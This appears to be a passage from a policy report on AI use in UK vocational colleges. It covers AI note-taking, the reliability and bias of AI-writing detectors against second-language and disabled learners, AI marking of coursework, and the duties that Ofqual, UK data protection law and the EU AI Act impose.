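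If the college still wants to record, the main risks are a false or missing statement about support, exposure of sensitive conversations, and a learner who says less because a device is listening. The college could reduce errors and omissions by testing the tool on staff volunteers with a range of accents and speech impairments, then reviewing drafts as described above. To protect sensitive conversations, it would need an institutional contract that rules out training on the recordings, tight limits on who can open them, and staff who pause recording when the conversation turns to relatives. It should delete the recording and transcript soon after the learner has checked the plan. Deleting them earlier would be better for privacy, but nobody could then settle a dispute about what Megan said.

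The third risk requires giving learners a genuine choice about being recorded. Bruff described children who disliked recording devices because of past police interviews, and a refugee may feel the same after an asylum interview. The meeting invitation should explain the tool and offer handwritten notes as an alternative, without delaying the plan. This choice is a safeguard, but the college would still need a lawful basis and a special category condition for the recording.

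People seem to accept these tools more readily when they know someone checks the output. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) gave 1,127 carers in England different versions of a social care assessment. At the CELCIS webinar, Meers reported that attitudes were much less favourable when the description did not mention a human check. With a check, AI notes scored better than manual ones on some measures, including transparency, but worse on privacy and on whether the person felt treated as more than a case.

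Some risk would remain after all this, mostly from omissions that neither the coordinator nor the learner notices. A college could reasonably accept that risk for many learners, provided that staff can correct a plan quickly and the exams office asks the learner before it drops an adjustment. The coordinator should take the notes herself if the tool cannot reliably transcribe a learner's speech.

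## Accusing learners of AI misuse on the evidence of detection software

Learners whose accents cause speech recognition errors may also be more likely to have their writing mistaken for AI-generated text. AI detectors are now a common check on coursework, and awarding bodies use them in cases where a learner can lose a qualification. The best detectors now make very few mistakes on published prose. But none of the tests described here used further education coursework, and even a small error rate leads to false accusations when a college checks thousands of assignments.

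### What a detector measures

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is by using a language model to calculate how probable each word was, given the words before it. After "The nurse washed her", the word "hands" is very likely and "bicycle" is not. The detector combines these probabilities into a figure called perplexity, the inverse of their geometric mean. If each word had a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10. AI text tends to have low perplexity because chatbots favour likely words. Some also measure burstiness, or how much the predictability varies across the text.

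Other detectors are classifiers, models trained on labelled examples of human and AI texts to tell the two apart. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that these classifiers still largely measure the same thing as perplexity, which is how typical the writing is.

Both methods produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher threshold flags fewer honest writers but misses more AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that education should set a strict limit on false positives (people's own work wrongly flagged as AI) and accept that more AI text will go undetected.

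A detection score is weaker evidence than a plagiarism match. If a learner has copied a web page, the tutor can compare the two texts. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, points out that an AI essay usually has no close match in any database, so the tutor has nothing to compare it with. Hao also warns that detectors are much less accurate on short answers and perform poorly on text that a person and an AI system wrote together. The chance that a learner cheated also depends on how many learners cheat, so a score of 84% does not mean there is an 84% chance that the learner cheated.

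### Bias against second-language writers

The best-known evidence of bias is now old. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89.

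Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's, and the false positive rate fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 57%. This is good evidence that restricted vocabulary was causing the errors. A learner could therefore have reduced the risk of a false accusation by using ChatGPT, even though detectors are meant to identify text it has produced.

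The samples were small, though, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a 2019 model. The two groups also differed in age and task. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent bias against groups of writers may come from the conditions in which they usually write, because tightly prescribed writing may look more like a machine's. That would be a problem for vocational courses, where every learner may have to explain the same three hazards under the same headings.

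Later studies differ on how much bias remains. Hao cites large 2024 studies in which carefully developed detectors were not necessarily biased against non-native writers. Hao and several of the researchers behind those studies work for ETS, the company behind TOEFL, and their detectors were built for standardised tests with known questions. Turnitin, which sells a detector to colleges and universities, also reports that it shows no significant bias for texts above its minimum length. However, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 study of sixteen systems that labelled English learners' essays as machine-written more often than other people's.

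The choice of detector can matter more than the writer's first language. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT came out. One detector flagged almost none of the manuscripts and another flagged all of them. Professional human editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%. The study had no native speakers for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the false flagging was due to bias against non-native speakers.

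There is less evidence on disabled learners, who are numerous in further education. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four open-source detectors on American school essays and other texts. One detector was much worse at recognising human writing by disabled students than by other students, two showed little difference, and the fourth did better on the disabled students' work. A college therefore cannot assume that a detector is fair to dyslexic learners just because another one was.

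### How good the current detectors are

The leading commercial detectors have become much better at recognising ordinary human prose. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 passages of about 500 words each, all written by people before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. A detector that made no errors on 495 passages could still have a false positive rate of about 0.6%. The passages were also by well-known writers, so the results may not hold for adults in their second year of English classes.

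Jabarian and Imas found similar results in 1,992 human passages, including news articles and restaurant reviews. Pangram made almost no errors, even on short texts. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests* reports that the other two commercial products wrongly flagged 1% or less of the longer passages but made more errors on very short ones. A free detector is a much worse choice. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of the same study, reports that open-source options misclassified up to 78% of human text.

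The more serious problem for colleges is work that a learner wrote and AI then polished. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither detector flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. When an AI model revised the abstracts to improve the prose, GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% of them and Pangram 64% to 80%. These revisions went further than correcting spelling, but a college might well permit them. At Bridgend College, for example, a learner working at level 5 may use AI to improve their writing, so a flag would not show whether they had broken the rules.

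Learners who want to cheat can avoid detection fairly easily. Karr and colleagues put the AI-revised and AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, and the two detectors then missed more than 96% of them. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram could still detect AI text disguised by a different humanizer, so the result depends on which humanizer and detector are used. Still, a learner who openly uses AI to tidy up their sentences may be more likely to be flagged than one who pays to disguise an essay written entirely by AI.

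The risk of a false accusation also depends on how staff read the results. Some detectors can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT when only "AI" labels counted. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less certain results.

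None of these tests covered Turnitin. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports Turnitin's own false positive rates, which are below 1% for documents and below 4% for sentences. Turnitin has also acknowledged a "slightly higher-than-comfortable" false positive rate on submissions under 300 words, and many answers in vocational coursework are shorter than that.

### Why a small error rate can mislead

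Suppose a college receives 1,000 submissions, of which AI wrote 100, and its detector flags 80 of those. Learners wrote the other 900 themselves. The table shows how many of those 900 the detector would wrongly flag. It also covers a separate group of 100 second-language learners, 10 of whom used AI. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Group and false positive rate | AI work flagged | Honest work flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
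|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 submissions, 1% | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 1,000 submissions, 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 100 second-language learners, 20% | 8 | 18 | 69% |

At 5%, a tutor who treated every flag as proof would be wrong more than a third of the time. In the second-language group, most of the accused would be innocent, even though the detector catches AI text equally well in all three cases.

The 20% rate is far below the average that Liang and colleagues found in 2023 but far above what the best products achieve on professional writing. Nobody knows the right figure for a particular college's ESOL learners. The college could estimate it roughly by running the detector on work that similar learners wrote under supervision, provided it may lawfully use that work.

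Even a 1% false-positive rate is worrying when a detector checks many papers. Do (2026), in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, reports that Vanderbilt University in the United States had put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year. At 1%, that could mean around 750 false flags, and the university switched the detector off. The risk also builds up for each learner. If errors were random, a learner who handed in 20 honest assignments would have about an 18% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on learners whose writing style triggers the detector.

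### From a flag to an accusation

Estyn found that some learners in Wales fear their own writing looks artificial, although awarding bodies have rarely disqualified anyone. Estyn does not report whether detectors played a part in the disqualifications.

The best-documented mass accusation comes from a university rather than a college. In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Bergin (2025) reports, from internal documents, that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated" but did not disclose how many students it had wrongly accused. It dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation.

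One of the students it cleared, a nursing student called Madeleine, waited six months for the outcome. Meanwhile her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. A trainee paramedic received a report that attributed 84% of his essay to AI. When he asked for further evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting.

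The university says it immediately dismissed any case based on Turnitin alone, but documents obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC indicate that staff regularly relied on the Turnitin report by itself. The university had known about problems with the detector for more than a year before dropping it in March 2025.

An investigation can go wrong even when staff talk to the student. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a case at an English university in which a student whose first language was not English told a misconduct panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The higher education ombudsman partly upheld the student's complaint, finding among other things that the university had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

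### Essays, scores and search histories as personal data

Australian Catholic University also asked accused students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice it has since ended. A search history can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a plan to leave a violent partner, and little of it is relevant to who wrote an essay. A college that made the same demand would struggle to show that collecting this data was necessary.

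Uploading an essay to a detector is itself a use of personal data. The college needs a lawful basis and a contract with the detection company, and it should tell learners about the check before they hand in their work. A tutor who pastes an essay they suspect into a free detector discloses it much as they would by pasting it into a personal ChatGPT account. Removing the learner's name helps protect privacy. Sending only a short extract would also help, but it makes the result less reliable.

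The detection score also becomes personal data once the college links it to a learner, who can normally ask for a copy and challenge its accuracy. If the college clears the learner, it should record that prominently or delete the score, since a tutor who later finds an 84% may not check whether the learner was cleared. Legal limits on automated decisions also apply if nobody exercises real judgement over the result.

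### What the awarding bodies require

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ) represents large British awarding bodies, including AQA, OCR, Pearson and WJEC, and sets common rules for school exams and many of their vocational qualifications. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) defines misuse as submitting work that is not one's own after using AI without proper acknowledgement. Learners who use AI as a source must name the tool and the date, keep a copy of their questions and its answers, and explain how they used it. They earn no marks for anything the AI did.

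JCQ allows colleges to use detectors as part of a "holistic approach" that considers all the available information. It acknowledges that accuracy varies with, among other things, the writer's competence in English, and suggests that a second detector may provide additional evidence. But a second detector's result is worth less than it seems, because two detectors that both respond to predictable writing may make the same mistake, as seven did on 18 of the TOEFL essays.

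Other bodies also advise against relying on detectors alone. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), advice from England's qualifications regulator, tells awarding organisations to treat detection tools as sources of evidence "rather than as sole determinants". Eduqas' *Guidance for teachers preventing AI misuse in assessments* advises comparing the work with the student's earlier pieces, talking to the student, and considering detectors without relying on them entirely. BCS's *Using AI in assessments policy*, from the professional body for IT, lists grammar checkers, translation and speech recognition alongside ChatGPT. A disabled learner may use some of these every day, so a college should find out what support a learner normally has before it investigates.

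If a tutor has doubts before the learner signs the declaration that the work is their own, JCQ lets the college resolve the matter itself. After the signature, the college must report suspected misuse to the awarding body. Penalties range from a warning to disqualification and a ban on taking exams for a set period. Awarding bodies can also penalise staff who knowingly accept inauthentic work, so tutors have reason to take their doubts seriously.

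A small penalty can stop a learner from getting a vocational qualification. In one of JCQ's published cases, a learner taking WJEC's Level 3 Diploma in Criminology had copied AI-generated notes into one part of an assessment. WJEC removed the marks for that section only, but the diploma requires learners to meet every assessment criterion, so the learner did not get the qualification.

Most of JCQ's examples involve evidence besides a detector score. The criminology assessor noticed that one section did not match the rest, the prepared notes contained the same words, and the learner admitted using AI. But one GCSE candidate denied using it. AQA relied on a high detector score, American spellings and unusually sophisticated answers, and later found that the candidate's computer had not been set up to block the internet.

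Another case is more troubling for second-language learners. An A-level art student researched in their own language and translated the material with DeepL but did not acknowledge it. OCR gave the student zero marks for the whole component. The published account is confusing because the student reportedly knew that this was forbidden but did not realise that DeepL used AI. A college with many ESOL learners should explain the rule on translation tools separately, because "do not use ChatGPT" would not have warned this student.

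### The case for keeping detectors

Hao compares banning detectors to banning cars because of accidents, and argues for training and safeguards instead. The comparison is slightly too favourable to detectors, because drivers usually choose to take the risk and learners do not. But abandoning detectors would leave tutors to rely on instinct, which can also be biased. Several of JCQ's warning signs, such as a change in style or unexpected vocabulary, could mean that a learner's English has improved or that someone helped with proofreading.

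A detector is much more useful when a tutor already has good reason to doubt the work. Suppose a tutor has 100 essays that cite invented references or include content the course never covered, and AI wrote half of them. A detector that catches 80% of AI work and wrongly flags 5% of honest work would flag 40 of the AI essays and two or three of the others. Only about 6% of the flags would be wrong, compared with 36% when the college checked everyone.

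This works only if the tutor's doubts are independent of what the detector measures. If a tutor is suspicious because an essay sounds too smooth, a high score may just reflect the same smoothness. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites an experiment in which an "AI" label influenced readers more than the text did, so a tutor should also read the essay and note any concerns before seeing a score.

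Staff may not follow even a sensible rule when they are busy marking. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* states that high scores do not automatically lead to allegations. But the student magazine Farrago interviewed students, tutors and student representatives there and found that people often did not clearly distinguish a flag from evidence.

### Discussions, drafts and practical work

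Talking to the learner is usually the best next step. JCQ suggests a short conversation to check that students understand their work and that it reflects their own thinking. A tutor might ask why a trainee carer chose one way of moving a resident over another, and what would change if the resident had dementia. At fifteen minutes each, a class of 24 would take six hours, so a college may have to limit these conversations to a sample or the most important assignments. A nervous learner, or one who speaks English less well than they write it, may know more than they can explain on the spot. They should have time to prepare, and an interpreter or other support if the assessment allows it.

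Observed practical work suits many vocational courses. Ofqual notes that live performances, demonstrations and physical objects carry different risks from essays, images or code, which AI can generate more easily. An assessor who watches a learner wire a socket does not need detection software to know who did the work. But observation takes assessors' time and workshop space, and it may not show whether the learner understands the regulations or can write a clear report for a customer.

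Drafts and version histories are easier to collect. A tutor who has seen an outline, a weak first draft and a better second one has good evidence of how the work developed. But a determined cheat can fake these stages, and an honest learner who writes on a phone during a lunch break may have no history to show. Hao reports promising results from keystroke records, which capture pauses and corrections. Such records are much more intrusive than an outline, and they can also identify a writer by their typing, in which case they become biometric data.

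Supervised writing is the simplest way to establish authorship, but it changes what an assignment measures. Ofqual's example is an assessment of research skills, which may no longer work properly without internet access. JCQ defends coursework because it lets students demonstrate skills that exams cannot assess. A tutor could have learners research at home and write up their conclusions in class, though some would need extra time, a reader or a quiet room.

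Colleges cannot make all these changes alone, because awarding bodies set many of the tasks and conditions. Where a college writes its own assignments, it could start with those that combine a long written answer, no supervision and a large effect on the final result. If no reasonable safeguard works, Ofqual advises that an awarding organisation may need to replace or remove the assessment.

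## Marking learners' work with AI, and the rules on automated decisions

Some colleges use AI to mark learners' work as well as to check who wrote it. At Coleg Gwent in south-east Wales, where learners were sitting several exams in a short time, the college's business team worked with an awarding body on a trial in which both human markers and Examiner AI marked mock exam scripts. Estyn reports "closely aligned outcomes". The time saved allowed teachers to add another mock exam, so learners got feedback sooner and more often.

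An extra mock is useful because a learner who finds out in March that she describes when the question asks her to evaluate still has time to practise. But Estyn does not report how many scripts the college marked, how far apart the AI's and human marks were, or how many grades would have changed. It also doesn't report whether the human markers had already seen the AI's marks, or whether two people would have disagreed as much. The trial was meant to support feedback, so the comments matter too, because a correct mark with a wrong explanation could lead a learner to revise the wrong topic.

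### How matching averages can hide large errors

Suppose five learners sit a mock exam marked out of 100, with a pass at 40, a merit at 55 and a distinction at 70. The marks below are invented.

| Learner | Human mark | AI mark | Difference | Human grade | AI grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aled | 28 | 43 | +15 | Fail | Pass |
| Beth | 41 | 45 | +4 | Pass | Pass |
| Callum | 52 | 50 | −2 | Pass | Pass |
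| Dina | 63 | 58 | −5 | Merit | Merit |
| Efa | 76 | 64 | −12 | Distinction | Merit |
| Average | 52 | 52 | 0 | | |

The two averages are identical, and both markers put the learners in the same order. The correlation, which measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, is about 0.98 out of 1. A college could truthfully call these outcomes closely aligned, even though the AI told Aled he had passed and a tutor would have told him he was 12 marks short. If he believes the AI, he may spend the next month revising for a different exam.

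The average size of the differences, ignoring the plus and minus signs, is 7.6 marks, which is much more informative than the two averages. The college should also count the changed grades (two out of five here) and look closely at the biggest errors. It would need the same figures for two human markers, because a second tutor might have given Aled 35.

The pattern in the table is plausible. Ofsted's *‘The biggest risk is doing nothing’* (2025) reports research in which AI tools struggled to identify high-scoring and low-scoring essays. A tool that avoids extreme marks will look most accurate in a class of average learners and will be least accurate for those who most need help or a harder task.

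### Accuracy, consistency and bias

There is no good general evidence yet that AI can mark high-stakes qualifications properly. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English qualifications regulator Ofqual, concludes that each qualification needs its own evidence, based on its own questions and candidates. By that standard, Coleg Gwent would learn little about marking childcare assignments from a successful trial on business mocks.

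According to Williamson, an AI tool's marks must reflect what the assessment is meant to measure, even if they closely match those of human markers. For example, a tool that rewards only length will agree with tutors most of the time if stronger learners usually write more. Once learners notice, they will pad their answers, and the tool's marks will no longer match the tutors' marks.

The most favourable figure comes from an industry body, the e-Assessment Association. Its *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI agreed with carefully checked human marks more than 91% of the time, across tens of thousands of responses. The association does not name the project or say whether a one-mark difference counted as agreement. At that rate, if the disagreements were random, AI and human marks would match on every answer in only about 15% of papers with 20 questions.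 Many of the differences might be small, and some would cancel out, so the agreement rate for single answers is weak evidence of how accurate a learner's final grade would be.

Percentage agreement can mislead even more in vocational courses, where an assessor often decides only whether a learner has met each criterion. If 90% of learners meet a criterion, a tool that passes everyone will match the assessor's decisions 90% of the time without identifying any of the learners who need help.

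In the association's example, the system referred answers to a person when its confidence was low. This is sensible, but Williamson warns that an AI system's confidence does not necessarily reflect its accuracy. Staff would therefore also need to check some of the marks the system gave with high confidence.

Generative AI may also give the same script a different mark on a different day. Older marking engines, trained on human-marked scripts, give identical answers identical marks. A college can test for this variation by running the same 20 scripts through the tool three times. If Beth's script gets 38, 41 and 45, whether she passes depends on luck. Averaging several runs would reduce the random variation, but it would not correct the error if the tool overrates Aled's work every time. The college should repeat the test when the supplier changes the underlying model, which may happen mid-course.

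Human markers are not perfectly consistent either. The e-Assessment Association points to fatigue and to "marker drift", in which people gradually become stricter or more lenient. This is a good reason to compare AI with real tutors rather than with an ideal examiner.

Bias is harder for a single college to detect. Williamson reports studies in which AI marking performed differently across demographic groups. A system trained on human marks may copy the markers' prejudices. A general-purpose chatbot has not learned from those marks but may have other biases from its training data, which the college cannot inspect.

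Second-language learners may be at particular risk when AI marks a test that is not about English. Suppose a catering learner writes, "Raw chicken not on top, blood go down on salad." She knows how to store meat safely and should get the mark. But much of the research on automated essay scoring concerns texts of about 300 words, marked for the quality of the writing, often in tests of English as an additional language. A tool that judges writing quality well could still be bad at marking answers on food hygiene. A tutor could check by rewriting a dozen correct answers in simple or ungrammatical English, without changing the content, and seeing whether the marks fall.

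AI also has trouble with unexpected answers. Williamson explains that short answers are hardest to mark automatically when learners can be right in many ways that nobody can fully predict. According to Ofsted, AI is particularly bad at recognising exceptional and original work. A trainee electrician who finds a fault safely but works in a different order from the mark scheme could lose marks despite good reasoning.

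There is even less evidence on using AI to mark practical work. The research that Williamson and Ofsted describe covers exams, essays and short written answers, so it doesn't show that AI can assess a weld or the way a trainee carer moves a resident. AI could mark the learner's written account of the job instead, but a learner who welds badly and writes well might then get a higher mark than a better welder who writes poorly.

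### Checking the marks without marking everything twice

If a tutor takes 15 minutes to mark each of 24 scripts, the job takes six hours. Marking them all again after the AI would save no time. Checking a random six would take an hour and a half, but if the AI has badly misjudged three of the 24, there is a 40% chance that the sample will miss all three.

Reading the AI's mark first weakens the check further, since people tend to accept a machine's output, as doctors did with faulty drafts. The tutor could instead mark every script herself, have the AI mark them separately, and recheck any script where the two differ by more than a few marks. This saves little time but may catch her mistakes. Williamson sees this kind of quality assurance as a promising use of AI but also warns that people who mark less may lose their expertise.

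An AI marking tool that is reasonable for a weekly quiz may be unreasonable for a final assignment. A learner who disagrees with a quiz mark can ask the tutor the next morning, and nobody's place on a course depends on that mark.

Learners should know about AI marking before they hand in their work. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) observes that university students tend to oppose it vehemently. College learners may be less hostile, since those in Wales told Estyn that they valued clearer and quicker feedback. Some, however, resented staff who marked with AI but forbade learners to use it.

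### Ofqual's rule against AI as the only marker

In England, AI is not allowed to be the only marker of work that counts towards a regulated qualification. Ofqual confirmed this in a letter to all awarding organisations in September 2023 and explained its reasons in a policy paper in April 2024. Its rules require human judgement in marking decisions. Ofqual (2024) also took a precautionary view that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marks unfair. Unfair marks could affect many learners, as about 240 awarding organisations issue some 11 million certificates a year. Ofqual also thinks that using AI as the only invigilator of a remote exam is unlikely to comply with its rules.

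Ofqual replaced the paper on 16 July 2026 with a version that puts more emphasis on innovation and growth. The rule has not changed. In its notice, which BATOD reproduces for teachers of deaf learners in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, Ofqual says "our regulatory approach remains the same".

Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person, and that the ban on using AI as the sole marker applies to colleges and training providers as well as exam boards. This matters in further education because tutors mark a great deal of vocational coursework on an awarding body's behalf. It will matter more under apprenticeship reforms, which will let training providers mark parts of an apprentice's assessment with what Ofqual calls "appropriate oversight".

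Ofqual's rule does not cover mock exams, because their marks do not count towards the qualification. It would not have applied directly to Coleg Gwent anyway, since Wales has its own regulator, Qualifications Wales.

It is less clear how much a person has to do before AI stops being the "sole" marker. A tutor who reads each assignment and then considers the AI's suggestion is using her own judgement, but one who approves 40 marks in five minutes is not, even if the paperwork records a human review. Williamson describes options between these extremes, such as having people re-mark a sample or monitor the overall statistics, and calls the amount of human involvement needed a key question for regulators. A cautious college would have a tutor read every piece of work that counts towards a grade.

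### UK law on automated decisions

Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR barred organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects without human involvement, unless a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article, and organisations across the UK can now make such decisions on most of the usual lawful bases, provided they put safeguards in place.

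The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and have a person intervene. For an AI-marked assignment, a named tutor would need to be able to reread the work and change the mark, because having the same software mark it again would not be enough.

These rules apply when a decision is significant and has no meaningful human involvement. A final grade is almost certainly significant, because it can decide whether someone gets a job or a university place, while a practice quiz mark is unlikely to be. Mock marks can also become significant. If a college uses Aled's mock result to decide whether to enter him for the real exam, an AI error in the mock has much the same effect as an error in the exam.

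Stricter limits still apply to significant automated decisions that rely on special category data. The organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a contractual or legal justification combined with a substantial public interest. These limits could affect the learner who wrote about leaving Sudan. It is debatable whether a mark for her grammar relies on the sensitive details in her essay, but a college would be unwise to assume that it doesn't. If the college asked for her consent, it would again face the problem of whether a learner can refuse the person who grades her.

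Data protection law would now allow some automated final marks that Ofqual's rule forbids. A college in England that relied on automatic marking for coursework could therefore break the awarding body's rules, even if the supplier's claim that the marking complies with the UK GDPR is true.

### High-risk AI under the EU's AI Act

The EU regulates AI in education through a separate law, the AI Act, as well as through the GDPR. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In education and vocational training, it lists systems intended to:

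- decide who gets a place, or which institution people attend
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning
- assess what level of education a person should receive or can access
- monitor learners for prohibited behaviour during tests.

Ofsted's 2025 report is therefore wrong to state that "All AI in education is classed as high risk". A college that believed this might avoid harmless tools, or treat all tools alike and give too little attention to the few that need it. The report also contrasts Estonia's voluntary guidance with the EU's approach, although Estonia is in the EU and subject to the AI Act. The table shows how some common uses would probably be classified under the Act.

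| Use in a vocational college | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for a nursing assistant course | High-risk: admission |
| Marking a written test or a mock exam | High-risk: evaluating learning outcomes |
| Placing adults in beginner or intermediate English | High-risk: deciding the level |
| Watching for cheating through a webcam during a test | High-risk: monitoring tests |
| Drafting a lesson plan from a published syllabus | Not high-risk |
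| Rewriting a handout in plain language | Not high-risk |
| Answering questions about term dates | Not high-risk, but people must know they are dealing with AI |

In England, Ofqual's rule does not cover mock exams because the marks don't count, but the EU's AI Act probably does, because a mock evaluates what someone has learned and influences what they study next.

Some listed uses are exempt from the high-risk category if they do not pose a significant risk, for example because the system performs a narrow procedural task or checks work a person has already completed. The Act's introductory text gives the example of software that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern, which is close to the quality assurance that Williamson favours. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt, and a supplier that relies on the exemption has to document why it applies.

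Other cases are hard to classify. AI detectors look for prohibited behaviour, but the Act mentions behaviour "during tests", and coursework is not normally a test. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, which may settle some of these questions.

### Emotion recognition and AI literacy

The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in education and at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A college could not use webcam software that scores how bored its learners look in an online class. An apprentice has this protection both at college and at work.

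The ban applies only to emotion recognition, which the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a way of moving. Software that detects anxiety in a learner's voice would therefore be banned, but software that finds signs of distress in the wording of an essay probably would not. The essay software could still be intrusive, and the GDPR would still apply to it.

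Every organisation that uses AI professionally, however low the risk, also has a duty concerning AI literacy, which means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Originally, a college had to ensure that its staff were sufficiently AI literate. Since July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has only required it to take measures that support their literacy. It does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

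The measures should take account of how staff will use the AI and on whom. A useful session for tutors who mark migrants' work might have them compare the AI's marks for the same answer written in good and poor English. A general video about the history of AI would not help them notice when the catering learner loses a mark she has earned, even if a lenient inspector might accept it. The duty covers staff and others who operate AI for the college, so the college would have to decide for itself what to teach its learners.

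### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Much published guidance on the Act is now out of date because the EU changed the timetable in July 2026. The duties for high-risk systems in education were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* both give the new date as 2 December 2027. The EU blames the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies to check products.

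The EU has postponed only part of the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, points out that they did not cancel any duty already in force. The ban on emotion recognition and the original literacy duty have applied since 2 February 2025. From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI that generates intimate images without consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The first ban is relevant to any college where learners might use a "nudify" app on a classmate.

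Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin may have longer to comply, unless their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas notes that the amendments clarify this grace period. Public authorities have a separate deadline, so a publicly funded college should not assume that an old marking tool is exempt.

### What a vocational provider will have to do

The Act distinguishes between the provider of an AI system, which develops it or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A college that buys a marking tool is normally a deployer. The provider is responsible for most of the technical work, such as testing and documentation.

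From December 2027, a college that uses a high-risk marking tool will have to follow the supplier's instructions and assign trained people with the authority to overrule the tool. It must enter only suitable material. A tool designed for typed English essays, for example, may not work for photographs of handwritten Dutch. The college must also monitor the results, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the college could have to report marks that discriminate against an ethnic group.

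The college must tell learners if it uses the tool to make decisions about them or to help staff make those decisions. If a decision has a significant adverse effect on a learner, they can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in it, and the mark alone would hardly be enough. The college must also tell staff and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system at work, and public bodies must register their use of such a system.

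Public colleges, and private ones that provide public services, must assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. This assessment overlaps with a DPIA, and the 2026 amendments let a college refer to or reuse the relevant parts. The rights assessment must still cover who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the tool and what learners can do if it goes wrong.

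The amendments also allow a college to use special category data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to check whether a tool discriminates. It can do this only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and it has to protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. A small college may have too few learners in each group for a reliable result, and the rules on sharing could make it harder to combine data with other colleges.

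Colleges should be especially careful with general-purpose chatbots. A college that sets up a chatbot to mark coursework, when it was not sold for assessment, may itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with far heavier duties. Under the amended Act, the original developer would normally have to help with documentation and testing, but not if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A specialist marking tool costs more than a chatbot subscription, but its supplier carries most of these duties.

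The Act does not cover a college in Leeds that marks local learners' work with AI. But it does cover organisations outside the EU when people use their AI systems' output in the EU. A British awarding body that used AI to mark scripts for learners in Dublin would probably have to comply.

### Binding rules or guidance

Other countries leave more to professional judgement. The Australian Skills Quality Authority, which regulates vocational training in most of Australia, enforces general standards that took effect in July 2025. The standards require assessment to be fair, valid and reliable but set no separate duties for AI marking. The regulator supplements them with guidance. Training providers must therefore show that their marks are sound, but can largely decide how. In England, the Department for Education also relies mainly on guidance and existing law for the AI that teachers use in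 class.

Guidance is quicker to change than legislation. The EU's high-risk rules became law in 2024 but will not apply to colleges until more than three years later, by which time the marking tools of 2024 will have been replaced. Guidance is also less of a burden on small providers. The EU acknowledged in its amendments that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected. A provider with a dozen staff might give up a useful mock-exam tool because it cannot manage the paperwork, and its learners would then wait longer for feedback. The e-Assessment Association argues that regulation should develop alongside the evidence and not act as a barrier, since human marking also has faults.

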